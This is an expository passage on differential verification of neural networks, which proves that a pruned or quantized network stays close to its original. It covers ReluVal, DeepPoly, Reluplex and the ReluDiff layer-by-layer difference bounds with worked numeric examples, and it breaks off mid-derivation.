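# Differential verification of neural networks: proving that a compressed network behaves like the original

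## Compressed networks, adversarial examples and formal proof

Differential verification is a way of proving that two closely related neural networks give nearly the same output on every input in a chosen set. Researchers developed it mainly to check compressed networks, which are smaller or less precise versions of trained networks, made to run on cheap hardware. Engineers usually check a compressed network by running it on a few thousand test examples and counting the errors. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) pointed out in *ReluDiff* that such testing can raise confidence but cannot prove anything about untested inputs.

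A differential verifier takes the original network f, the compressed network f', and an input region, usually a box that sets a minimum and maximum value for each input. It computes a lower and an upper limit on f'(x) − f(x) that hold for every x in the region. This pair of limits is called the difference bound.

### ReLU networks and how engineers shrink them

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum. Most verifiers assume that this function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A whole layer then computes max(0, Wx + b), where x holds the incoming numbers, W the weights and b the biases. The last layer usually has no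 ReLU. In a classifier, it outputs one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score.

Pruning removes parts of the network that seem to matter little. *Large Models for Small Devices* (Das, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which masks individual weights without changing the network's layout, from structured pruning, which removes whole components such as neurons. The two are mathematically similar, because setting a weight to 0 has the same effect as deleting it. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) represents a deleted neuron by setting all its incoming weights to 0, so that the pruned network f' keeps the shape of the original f.

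Quantization stores each number with fewer bits. The common rule divides a weight w by a step size S, rounds to a whole number, adds an offset Z and clips the result to what the format can hold:

q = clip(round(w/S) + Z, q_min, q_max)

With S = 0.02, Z = 0 and 8-bit integers, which run from −128 to 127, a weight of 0.537 becomes 27, which stands for 0.54. A weight of 3 would need the integer 150, so the rule reduces it to 127, which stands for 2.54. After pruning or quantizing, engineers often retrain the network to recover lost accuracy, so even the weights that pruning kept may differ from the originals.

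For illustration, Paulsen and colleagues use a cruder form of quantization that rounds every weight to the nearest whole number. One of their neurons computes max(0, 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂), which becomes max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂). How much the two versions differ depends on the input. At x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1, the original neuron gives 7.4 and the rounded one gives 8. At x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, both sums are negative, so both neurons give 0.

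Microcontrollers show the need for compression most clearly. The ATmega328P, the chip on the Arduino Uno board, has 2 KB of working memory and 32 KB of storage. LeNet-5, a small, old network for reading handwritten digits, needs 148 KB for its weights alone. In *Deep Microcompression*, Busoye, Busoye and Eigbe (2026) removed the filters and neurons with the smallest weights, then retrained and quantized the rest, reducing the weights to 16 KB. The compressed network runs on the chip and reads 98.17% of test digits correctly, against 99.42% for the original. On a larger board that could hold both networks, they estimated that the compressed one used 0.26 joules per digit and the original 15.6, although the original's figure was raised by the board having to emulate floating-point arithmetic in software. Another version had only 2.6 KB of weights but did not fit on the chip, because its intermediate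 values took up 5.7 KB of working memory. Memory is also a constraint for large models. Das and colleagues report that a model with seven billion parameters needs 28 GB at 32 bits per weight, 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits.

### What a test, a failed attack and a proof establish

An adversarial example is an input slightly and deliberately altered so that a network misclassifies it while a person notices nothing wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that hardly perceptible changes to an image could cause such errors. The usual formal definition, which Jung and Szyller (2026) also use in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, allows any change smaller than a fixed limit. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the allowed inputs form a box around the original image.

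High test accuracy does not protect a network against adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifted every pixel in its harmful direction by the same amount. With pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and a shift of 0.25, one network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Networks of that kind misread about 1% of ordinary test digits. The researchers attribute the errors to many small changes adding up. In a weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average size m, shifting every input by r in the worst direction changes the sum by r × m × n. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, the sum changes by 0.78.

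A tester may therefore search for bad inputs. If the search finds one, anyone can run it to confirm the failure, but a search that finds none is much harder to interpret. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) introduced the ReluVal verifier in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*. They examined 40 safety properties of ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. All 40 had violations, but a leading gradient-guided attack of the time found violations of only 24 when started from 50 random inputs, and of only 6 when started from 10. Newer attacks would probably do better, but failing to find a violation does not prove that none exists, however many attempts are made.

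Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) give the simplest form of the argument in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*. If bad inputs fill a fraction p of the region, N independent, uniformly random samples all miss them with probability (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a million, ten thousand samples miss with a probability of about 99%. To conclude anything from finding no bad inputs, the tester would already need to know that any bad inputs fill more than some minimum share of the region, and usually nobody knows that.

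A proof covers every input in the region, including those no tester would think to try. Jung and Szyller observe that one counterexample inside a certified region refutes the certificate, whereas a single adversarial example cannot refute a reported robust accuracy, because that figure already allows for failures. The proof does not cover inputs outside the region, so if the region is a box around one test image, the next image needs its own proof.

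### How a verifier bounds an output

A verifier cannot run a network on every point of a box, so it uses interval arithmetic to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d], and subtracting the second from the first gives [a − d, b − c]. Multiplying by a constant scales both ends, and swaps them if the constant is negative. ReLU turns [a, b] into [max(0, a), max(0, b)].

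The ranges these rules give include every value the network can reach, but they can also include many it cannot. In an example from Paulsen and Wang, x lies in [−1, 1] and a neuron adds 3x and −x. The range of 3x is [−3, 3] and the range of −x is [−1, 1], so the rules give [−4, 4] for the sum. But the sum is 2x, which stays within [−2, 2]. To reach 4, x would have to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second.

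A symbolic interval prevents this by giving each neuron lower and upper bounds that are linear formulas in the network's inputs instead of numbers. Subtracting [x, x] from [3x, 3x] gives [2x, 2x], and the verifier then substitutes the extreme values of x to get [−2, 2]. Replacing a formula with a number is called concretization, and it does no harm at the very end of the calculation.

Concretizing in the middle of the network can loosen the bounds considerably, and ReLU is the reason it happens there. A neuron is active over the region if its sum is never negative. ReLU leaves that sum unchanged, so the formulas carry on to the next layer. A neuron is inactive if its sum is never positive, and its output is 0. If the sum can take either sign, the neuron is unstable. The neuron in the example is unstable because its sum, 2x, runs from −2 to 2. Its output is 0 for negative x and 2x for positive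 x, and no single linear formula equals both. ReluVal therefore concretizes the output, using 0 as the lower bound and the number 2 as the upper bound.

The range [0, 2] is exact for this one neuron, but using it loses precision in the next step. Suppose the next neuron subtracts x from this output. The true result is the absolute value of x, which lies between 0 and 1. The verifier no longer has any record of how the output depends on x, so it computes [−1, 3], which is four times as wide as the true range. Other verifiers lose less precision by bounding the ReLU from above with a sloping line. When the sum s runs from l to u, with l negative and u positive, the line u(s − l)/(u − l) is never below max(0, s). In the example, that line is x + 1, and subtracting x leaves an upper bound of 1, where concretization gave 3.

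The remaining remedy is input splitting, which cuts the region into parts and verifies each separately. If [−1, 1] is cut at 0, the neuron is inactive on the left half, where the next neuron computes 0 − x, and active on the right half, where the next neuron computes 2x − x. Both expressions have the exact range [0, 1], so one cut removes the whole error. Splitting also helps plain intervals, though less. For 3x − x, the same cut narrows [−4, 4] to [−3, 3].

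Wang and colleagues show how such bounds can be used to prove a property of a toy network. The network takes the distance x to an approaching aircraft, between 4 and 6, and its angle y, between 1 and 5, and outputs a steering angle that must not exceed 20. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y and another computes x + y. Both are active for all inputs in these ranges, and the output is the first minus the second. Plain intervals give [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], which is too wide to prove the property. Symbolic intervals simplify the output to x + 2y, which lies in [6, 16], so the property holds. Plain intervals also prove it if the range of y is split in half, because the output bounds become [2, 20], just within the limit.

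A bound of 22 does not mean that the network ever outputs 22. When ReluVal gets an inconclusive bound, it tests a few concrete inputs to see whether any violates the property, and splits again if none does. Wang and colleagues prove that the overestimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N when every input range is split into N equal parts. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs makes 32 boxes, while doing the same for the 784 pixels of a digit image makes 2⁷⁸⁴. ReluVal therefore splits one input at a time, choosing the one with the largest estimated influence on the output.

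### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query. Interval methods are sound because each step keeps the true value between the bounds, which Paulsen and Wang write as LB(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ UB(x) for every x in the region. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every query is sound. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes the reverse case, a verifier that is complete but unsound. The paper's definition of completeness requires only that a verifier confirm every true property. A search that reports "safe" whenever it finds no bad input meets this definition because it will approve every safe network, but it will also approve some unsafe ones.

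The annual competition for verifiers of single networks scores an unsound answer far below no answer. In 2025, a correct verdict earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned none, and a wrong verdict lost 150 points (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with systematic splitting.

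No known complete verifier is fast in every case, because exact verification is NP-complete, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes. Each unstable neuron may be on or off, so with s of them a complete verifier may have to check 2^s combinations in the worst case, as Gokavarapu and colleagues point out. Thirty unstable neurons give over a billion combinations. An incomplete verifier that makes a fixed number of passes through the network takes time roughly proportional to the number of weights, but it cannot settle some queries.

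Even a sound verifier normally models a network as a formula over real numbers, but a device computes with rounded numbers, so a theorem about the formula may not hold for the program on the device. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which evaluates to 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision.

### Is the compressed network robust, and does it behave like the original?

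Robustness is a property of f' alone, and means that its answer stays the same on all inputs near a given one. Agreement means that f' and f give nearly the same output on the same input. Neither property guarantees the other. A network that answers "seven" to every image is perfectly robust but can't replace a digit reader, and a compressed network that matched f exactly would also have f's adversarial examples.

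Accuracy does not measure agreement either. The compressed LeNet-5 scored 1.25 percentage points below the original, a net loss of 125 digits on the standard test set of 10,000. It could have misread 155 digits that the original read correctly and corrected 30 of the original's mistakes, and the gap would be the same. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *SimCert*, call accuracy inadequate for safety-critical uses because it can hide particular inputs on which a network does much worse.

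A proof of agreement can also extend what engineers already know about f to f'. In the steering example, f never outputs more than 16 in the region. If a differential verifier proves that f' and f differ by at most 1 there, then f' never outputs more than 17 and meets the limit of 20 without a separate proof. But if f gives a wrong output somewhere in the region, the output of f' will be within 1 of that wrong value.

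## Up to 2019: why test scores and single-network verifiers left a gap

By 2019, engineers could compare a compressed network's test score with the original's and run a verifier on either network alone. Neither check bounds how far the two networks' outputs can differ on the same input. A test score counts errors without recording which inputs caused them, and the verifiers of the time could not efficiently bound the difference between two networks' outputs.

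### How much two similar scores can hide

If f is correct on a share a of the test inputs and f' on a share b, then the share on which exactly one of them is correct is at least |a − b| and at most the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b. For two networks that both score 90%, this share could be anything from 0 to 20%. For the compressed LeNet-5 and its original, it is between 125 and 241 of the 10,000 test digits. *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) notes that, in the extreme case, two models that each score 50% on a yes-or-no task might disagree on every input. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) sorts inputs by whether each model answers correctly, and proves that overall accuracy cannot guarantee stable behaviour on individual inputs. This sorting does not identify the inputs on which the two networks give different wrong answers.

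Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, measured how much compression changes a network's behavior in practice. For each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks from random starting weights. For each image, they compared the label that most of these networks gave with the majority label from 30 unpruned networks. They also counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy. The results below are for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with 50,000 test images.

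| Version | Test accuracy | Classes affected | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit integers only | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing 30% of the weights lowered accuracy by 0.22 percentage points, a net loss of about 110 correctly classified images, but it changed the usual label for 1,819. Some of those changes probably come from the randomness of training rather than compression, because 16-bit floating point, which alters each weight very slightly, changed the usual label for 2,019 images. Training randomness does not as easily explain the rise to 5,136 images at 90% pruning.

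The affected images were mostly difficult, and unpruned networks classified only 39.81% of them correctly. When 85 people examined a sample of 1,230 images, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They also found that 44% of the affected images required a choice between closely related classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the changes therefore did no harm, because the official label was already doubtful.

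Comparing a network directly with its own compressed copy avoids most of the training noise. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) quantized three image classifiers to 8 bits. The accuracy of one, ResNet50, fell from 72.1% to 70.1%. The quantized copy misclassified 1,510 images that the original had classified correctly, and corrected 925 of the original's mistakes. The drop in accuracy reflects only the net loss of 585, but 2,435 images, or 8.1% of the test set, changed between right and wrong. For the other two classifiers, the figures were 6.3% and 7.9%.

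### The same pattern in language models

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call answers "flips" if they change from right to wrong or from wrong to right when a language model is compressed. They found flips even when the original and compressed models had similar scores. The same happens in models that also take images. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) report that 4-bit quantization hardly affected one such model's accuracy but changed 265 of its 9,000 answers.

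The clearest example comes from reward models, networks that score answers for use in training or selection. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) asked such models which of two answers was better. Quantizing one model to 4 bits only moved its accuracy from 88.41% to 88.38%, but changed 119 of its 2,985 decisions, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. Across eight reward models and four ways of quantizing to 4 bits, between 1.1% and 12.3% of decisions changed.

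Shewale and colleagues explain most of these flips by the margin m, here the difference between the two answers' scores. If quantization adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to the margin, the decision flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. This probability is 16% for a margin of σ, 2.3% for 2σ, and 0.13% for 3σ. In the experiments, at least 89% of flips occurred at margins below 2σ. Larger models had a smaller share of their decisions in that range (7.0% with 8 billion parameters, 24.9% with 0.6 billion) and flipped less often.

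This formula describes typical behaviour and can't serve as a guarantee. It overestimated the overall flip rate every time for the reward models. For a general-purpose language model acting as a judge, it predicted 23.6%, but the actual rate was 37.6%. An adversary can also look for inputs with a small margin instead of drawing them at random.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, found a similar regularity in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Felicio gave each copy and its original the same preceding text and compared their probabilities at each position using total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. The flip rate, or the share of positions where the most probable token changed, was close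 to the average total variation. The median ratio was 1.05, so a copy with an average total variation of 0.05 would change about 5% of its choices. Total variation also sets a mathematical upper limit on the flip rate, but that limit allows several times more flips than compression produced. The flip rate and total variation both depend on the text used to measure them.

### Whether compression makes a network easier to attack

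The evidence on robustness is mixed. Hooker and colleagues tested their pruned networks on photographs with ordinary disturbances, such as blur, noise or fog, that were not chosen to cause errors. With 90% of the weights removed, accuracy fell 40% below that of the unpruned networks on images with one kind of speckle noise, but only 8% below on images with altered brightness.

*AERIAL* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) found that compression had almost no effect on accuracy under deliberate attack. The networks read brain signals and identify which of four movements a person is imagining, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. One network scored 57.39% on clean signals and 22.83% under attack. With half its weights pruned, it scored 58.38% and 23.60%, and with 8-bit quantization, 57.42% and 22.57%. With 70% of the weights removed, the network lost only two points under attack, but its score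 on clean signals was just 25.96%. Attacks built against the original worked nearly as well on the quantized copy, lowering its accuracy to 22.78%.

Compressed networks have sometimes resisted altered inputs better than their originals. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which quantized image classifiers did so for small changes but did worse for larger ones. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, tested language models that write code. They altered the instructions by capitalizing random letters, replacing words with synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. The quantized model held up better in 51.59% of the experiments and the original in 42.86%. But they made these changes at random and didn't search for the most damaging ones. They also compared how many points each model lost, which favours a model that starts with a lower score because it has less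 to lose.

Robustness results of this kind concern f' alone, or f and f' separately. Hao and colleagues instead looked for small changes to an image that would make the compressed network fail while the original still answered correctly. They succeeded for at least 92% of images with quantized networks and at least 98% with pruned ones. An engineer who checked one of these altered images on the original network would see nothing wrong. The 6–8% disagreement on test images was also a poor guide to the worst case, because nearly every image had a nearby point where the two networks disagreed.

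*Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (2021) describes a tool that searches for such disagreements so that developers can assess a compressed model before releasing it. Proving that two networks agree throughout a region still requires a verifier.

### Reluplex, ReluVal and DeepPoly

The best-known verifiers before 2020 each examined one network. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that takes a network and a property, written as linear equations, inequalities and ReLU constraints, and searches for an input that violates the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. If repairs fail, it splits the problem into two cases, with the neuron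 active in one and inactive in the other.

The earlier absolute-value example shows the procedure. For x in [−1, 1], let s = 2x, r = max(0, s) and y = r − x. To prove that y stays below 1.5, the solver searches for an x that makes y at least 1.5. It first treats r as any non-negative number and finds x = −1 and r = 0.5, which gives y = 1.5. But s is then −2, so r should be 0. Setting r to 0 lowers y to 1. Raising s to 0.5 instead moves x to 0.25, which lowers y to 0.25. Neither repair keeps y at 1.5 or above, so the solver splits the problem into two cases, s ≤ 0 and s ≥ 0. In both cases y is at most 1, so the property holds.

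Reluplex is complete but slow. Its developers tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, which have only 300 hidden neurons each. ReluVal, which uses symbolic intervals and input splitting, was on average 200 times faster on the same networks, according to Wang and colleagues. Within four hours, it proved a property that Reluplex had not settled after more than five days. ReluVal also rounds every bound outward to allow for floating-point error, whereas some of the counterexamples that Reluplex reported were false results caused by rounding.

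*An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which uses tighter bounds for unstable neurons. DeepPoly gives every neuron one lower and one upper bound, each a linear formula in terms of earlier neurons. For an unstable neuron whose sum s runs from l to u, the upper bound is the sloping line described earlier. The lower bound is either 0 or s, whichever encloses the smaller triangle with the upper line. The triangle's area is u(u − l)/2 for 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for s.

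In Singh and colleagues' example, a network adds max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1]. Each term can reach 2, so plain intervals give an upper limit of 4. DeepPoly bounds the terms from above by 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 and 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1, which add up to x₁ + 2, so its limit is 3. The true maximum is 2. DeepPoly is fast but incomplete because it normally makes a fixed number of passes and doesn't split. Singh and colleagues added splitting only to prove that a classifier withstands small rotations of an image.

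### Bounding each network separately

The obvious way to compare two networks with a single-network verifier is to bound each network's output separately and subtract one interval from the other. The resulting bounds on the difference are sound but usually far too wide.

Paulsen and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 2.1x and f'(x) = 2x for x in [−1, 1]. The separate ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting them gives a difference bound of [−4.1, 4.1]. The true difference, f'(x) − f(x), is −0.1x, which lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. As in the earlier example of 3x − x, subtracting the ranges doesn't account for x being the same in both terms.

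A better single-network verifier would not help here, because both output ranges are already exact. Subtracting one range from the other always gives a bound whose width is the sum of their widths, however similar the networks are. If f and f' are the same network and its output runs from 0 to 10, the bound on their difference is [−10, 10].

Input splitting helps because both output ranges shrink with the box. In the example, the bound on the difference reaches 0.1 + 2w in magnitude on a box of width w at either end of [−1, 1]. Proving that the difference stays below 0.15 therefore requires w to be less than 0.025, which means more than 80 equal boxes, even though the example has only one input and two functions without any ReLU.

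### The merged network

The alternative is to subtract the formulas before substituting values of x. For 2x and 2.1x, symbolic intervals give [2x, 2x] − [2.1x, 2.1x] = [−0.1x, −0.1x]. Substituting the extreme values of x then gives exactly [−0.1, 0.1], without any splitting.

To make an existing verifier do this for whole networks, Paulsen and colleagues wrote a tool that merges f and f' into one network. The first layer stacks the weights of f on top of those of f', so both receive the same input. Each later hidden layer has the weights of f in one block and those of f' in another, with zeros elsewhere, so no values pass between the two halves. A final layer subtracts the output of f from that of f', so any bound on the merged network's output is a difference bound. Merging an ACAS Xu network with its compressed copy gives a network with 600 hidden neurons.

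This advantage disappears when a neuron is unstable. Suppose f computes max(0, 2.1x) and f' computes max(0, 2x), again for x in [−1, 1]. ReluVal replaces the two outputs with the concrete intervals [0, 2.1] and [0, 2], and subtracting the first from the second gives [−2.1, 2]. The true difference is 0 for negative x and −0.1x for positive x, so it lies in [−0.1, 0]. The computed interval is 41 times too wide, as it was without the formulas.

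DeepPoly's sloping lines do no better on this example. They bound max(0, 2x) between 0 and x + 1, and max(0, 2.1x) between 0 and 1.05x + 1.05. Subtracting the lower line of one neuron from the upper line of the other again bounds the difference only to [−2.1, 2]. Each pair of lines correctly encloses one neuron's output, but neither pair includes the fact that the two outputs rise together.

Paulsen and colleagues show how the error grows in a slightly larger network, with two hidden layers and two inputs, x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5]. They compress it by rounding every weight to a whole number, which changes the neuron shown earlier from max(0, 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂) to max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂). The sums inside the two versions never differ by more than 1.1. But both versions are unstable, so ReluVal replaces their outputs with the intervals [0, 9.3] and [0, 10]. From those intervals alone, the difference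 could be anything from −9.3 to 10.

The later layers roughly double this error. ReluVal ends up with these formulas for the two outputs:

- f lies between −1.2x₁ − 1.1x₂ and −1.1x₁ − x₂ + 19.53.
- f' lies between −x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ − x₂ + 20.

When the verifier subtracts one from the other, the terms in x₁ and x₂ nearly cancel, but the constants remain. The lower limit of f' − f is 0.1x₁ − 19.53, which is −19.13 at x₁ = 4. Paulsen and colleagues give the full interval as [−19.13, 21.36], though they print it with the opposite sign. Bounding the two networks separately gave [−25.76, 22.93], so merging them narrowed the interval by only 17%. Most of the remaining width is overestimation, since their own method, ReluDiff, proves that the difference lies within [−0.53, 6.81].

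### Two identical networks

Paulsen and colleagues also tried the easiest possible case, in which f' is an exact copy of f, so the difference is 0 for every input. They merged the two copies and tried to prove with ReluVal and DeepPoly that the output stayed within a very small limit. ReluVal ran out of time after several hours. DeepPoly could not prove it however long it ran, because it had no way to refine its first answer. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second.

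An unstable neuron appears twice in the merged network, and ReluVal concretizes each copy to [0, u]. Subtracting one from the other gives [−u, u], even though the copies are always equal. Splitting the input region removes this error wherever the neuron becomes stable, but some of the resulting boxes usually still contain inputs on both sides of the point where the neuron switches on.

A neuron that computes max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, switches on along the diagonal of a square. If the verifier divides the square into an N × N grid, the neuron stays unstable in the N boxes on the diagonal, and the bound there is [−1/N, 1/N]. Proving a limit of 0.001 takes a little over 1,000 boxes on the diagonal alone, and no finite grid of this kind can prove that the difference is exactly 0. If the switching boundary ran diagonally across all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, the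 same precision would need on the order of 1,000⁴ boxes, or a trillion.

### What a complete verifier could do in principle

The merged network correctly describes the problem, and a complete verifier would eventually settle any query about it. ReluVal can also prove any limit above the true maximum difference if it splits often enough. The obstacle is therefore computing time, which was sometimes acceptable on easier queries.

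Paulsen and colleagues tested this on networks whose weights they had reduced from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point, allowing 30 minutes per query. On merged ACAS Xu networks, ReluVal proved 69 of 142 difference bounds and DeepPoly proved 8. For one group of these queries, ReluVal checked more than 66 million boxes. On a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, where every pixel could change by up to 3 of its 255 grey levels, ReluVal proved 47 of 100 queries and DeepPoly proved 34. Neither proved any on a wider network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons. When only three pixels could change, but by any amount, ReluVal proved all 100 queries on both digit networks, while DeepPoly proved 100 on the first and 80 on the second.

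Reluplex could not run on the merged networks, because it did not accept a layer without ReLUs in the middle of a network. This looks like a limitation of the program rather than its method, since two successive linear layers can always be multiplied into one. Reluplex would probably have been slower than ReluVal anyway, as it was on the separate ACAS Xu networks.

Verifying even a single network can take too much computation for complete verifiers. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran five of them on ordinary processors to check the robustness of image classifiers with ReLUs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they settled only 972 of 2,500 queries between them. Newer tools that use graphics processors, such as α,β-CROWN, settle many more.

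Merging makes the search harder because it doubles the number of neurons. If f and f' each have s unstable neurons, a complete verifier may face 2^(2s) combinations of active and inactive neurons in the worst case, instead of 2^s. With 30 unstable neurons in each network, that is more than a billion billion. Most of these combinations could never occur in two nearly identical networks, where a neuron and its counterpart are almost always active for the same inputs. But ReluVal and DeepPoly do not use the fact that each neuron in one half of the merged network has a near-copy in the other.

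## January 2020: ReluDiff bounds the difference layer by layer

ReluDiff, which Paulsen and colleagues released in January 2020, pairs each neuron of f with its counterpart in f' and bounds the difference between the two before moving to the next layer. A single-network verifier run on the merged network computes this difference only at the output, after each half has built up its own errors. Paulsen and colleagues took the term "differential verification" from software engineering, where it means checking a new version of a program against the old one. They presented the method in July 2020 at the International Conference on Software Engineering, which rated their code reusable.

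The pairing requires f and f' to have the same layers with the same number of neurons, so that only the weights differ. The user supplies the two networks, an input region and a limit ε, and ReluDiff tries to prove that |f'(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the region. It first computes a bound on the difference in a forward pass. If the bound lies between −ε and ε, the proof is finished. If not, ReluDiff runs both networks on a fixed number of concrete inputs and reports a counterexample if their outputs differ by ε or more on any of them. If it finds none, it uses a backward pass to choose one input variable, splits that variable's range in two, and repeats the procedure on each half. If time runs out first, it returns "unknown".

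### The difference after a weighted sum

For every pair of corresponding neurons, ReluDiff bounds the value in f, the value in f' and their difference, Δ. It computes the two value bounds with symbolic intervals, as ReluVal does. The difference bound has its own rules, one for the weighted sum and one for the ReLU.

Take a single connection between two neurons. Let a be the output of the earlier neuron in f and a' its output in f', and let w and w' be the weights of the connection. The connection carries wa in f and w'a' in f'. Adding and subtracting w'a gives

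w'a' − wa = w'(a' − a) + (w' − w)a

The new difference is therefore the old difference times the compressed weight, plus the original neuron's value times the change in weight. ReluDiff adds these terms over all the connections into a neuron. If compression also changed the bias, ReluDiff adds that change too.

In the first layer, the old difference is 0 because both networks receive the same input. The example from the previous section has x₁ in [4, 6] and x₂ in [1, 5], and rounding changes the sum 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ to 2x₁ − 2x₂. Both weights rise by 0.1, so the difference between the sums is

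0.1 × [4, 6] + 0.1 × [1, 5] = [0.4, 0.6] + [0.1, 0.5] = [0.5, 1.1]

The other neuron in that layer computes 1.1x₁ + x₂, which becomes x₁ + x₂. Only the first weight changes, by −0.1, so the difference is −0.1 × [4, 6] = [−0.6, −0.4]. Both bounds are exact.

Later layers also need the original neuron's value, a, and that is often known only roughly. The formula limits the damage because it multiplies a by the change in weight, which is usually small. The ReLU of 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ lies in [0, 9.3], and the rule in the next subsection bounds the difference between its two versions by [0, 1.1]. Suppose the next layer multiplies this neuron by 2.1 in f and by 2 in f'. The difference in what the connection carries is then

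2 × [0, 1.1] − 0.1 × [0, 9.3] = [0, 2.2] + [−0.93, 0] = [−0.93, 2.2]

The true range is about [0, 2.1]. Subtracting the two concretized outputs instead gives 2 × [0, 10] − 2.1 × [0, 9.3] = [−19.53, 20], which is almost 13 times as wide as ReluDiff's interval.

The identity is exact, but bounds calculated from it may be loose. Interval arithmetic treats a' − a and a as if they varied independently. Here it gets the lower limit of −0.93 by combining the smallest difference with the largest value, although no input produces both.

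ReluDiff bounds the final difference for the whole two-hidden-layer example network within [−0.53, 6.81] in one forward pass. This interval is 7.34 wide, compared with 40.49 for ReluVal on the merged network.

### Nine combinations of ReLU states

Each network then applies a ReLU to the neuron's weighted sum, written n in f and n' in f', so that n' = n + Δ. The sum may be inactive, active or unstable in each network, which makes nine combinations. For each combination, the table shows the output difference, max(0, n') − max(0, n), that follows from the value bounds alone. The largest numeric values that n and n' can take are u and u'.

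| | f' inactive | f' active | f' unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| f inactive | 0 | n' | 0 to u' |
| f active | −n | Δ | −n to u' − n |
| f unstable | −u to 0 | n' − u to n' | −u to u' |

When neither neuron is unstable, the result is 0 or a formula that ReluDiff already has, and no precision is lost. Most neurons in two similar networks should be active in both or inactive in both. The ReLU leaves Δ unchanged if both neurons are active and reduces it to 0 if both are inactive, however far apart the sums are.

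When one neuron is inactive and the other unstable, the result is a plain interval, though usually a narrow one. If n is never positive and the networks are similar, n' can rise only slightly above 0, so u' is small.

In the remaining combinations, the value bounds alone can give very wide intervals. Suppose f's neuron is active with n in [0.5, 4], and Δ lies in [−1, 0.2]. The sum in f' then ranges from −0.5 to 4.2, so that neuron is unstable. The table gives limits of −4 and 3.7 for the difference between the two outputs, although the sums differ by at most 1.

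ReluDiff tightens these bounds by writing one sum in terms of the other. If f's neuron is active, its output is n, and the difference between the outputs is

max(0, n + Δ) − n = max(−n, Δ)

The formula covers two cases. If n + Δ is positive, both neurons are on and the outputs differ by Δ. If it is negative, the neuron in f' is off and the output falls from n to 0, a difference of −n. ReluDiff bounds the larger of −n and Δ by taking the larger of their lower limits and the larger of their upper limits. In the example, −n lies in [−4, −0.5] and Δ in [−1, 0.2], so the difference lies in [−1, 0.2].

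If the neuron is active in f' and unstable in f, ReluDiff writes n as n' − Δ:

n' − max(0, n' − Δ) = min(n', Δ)

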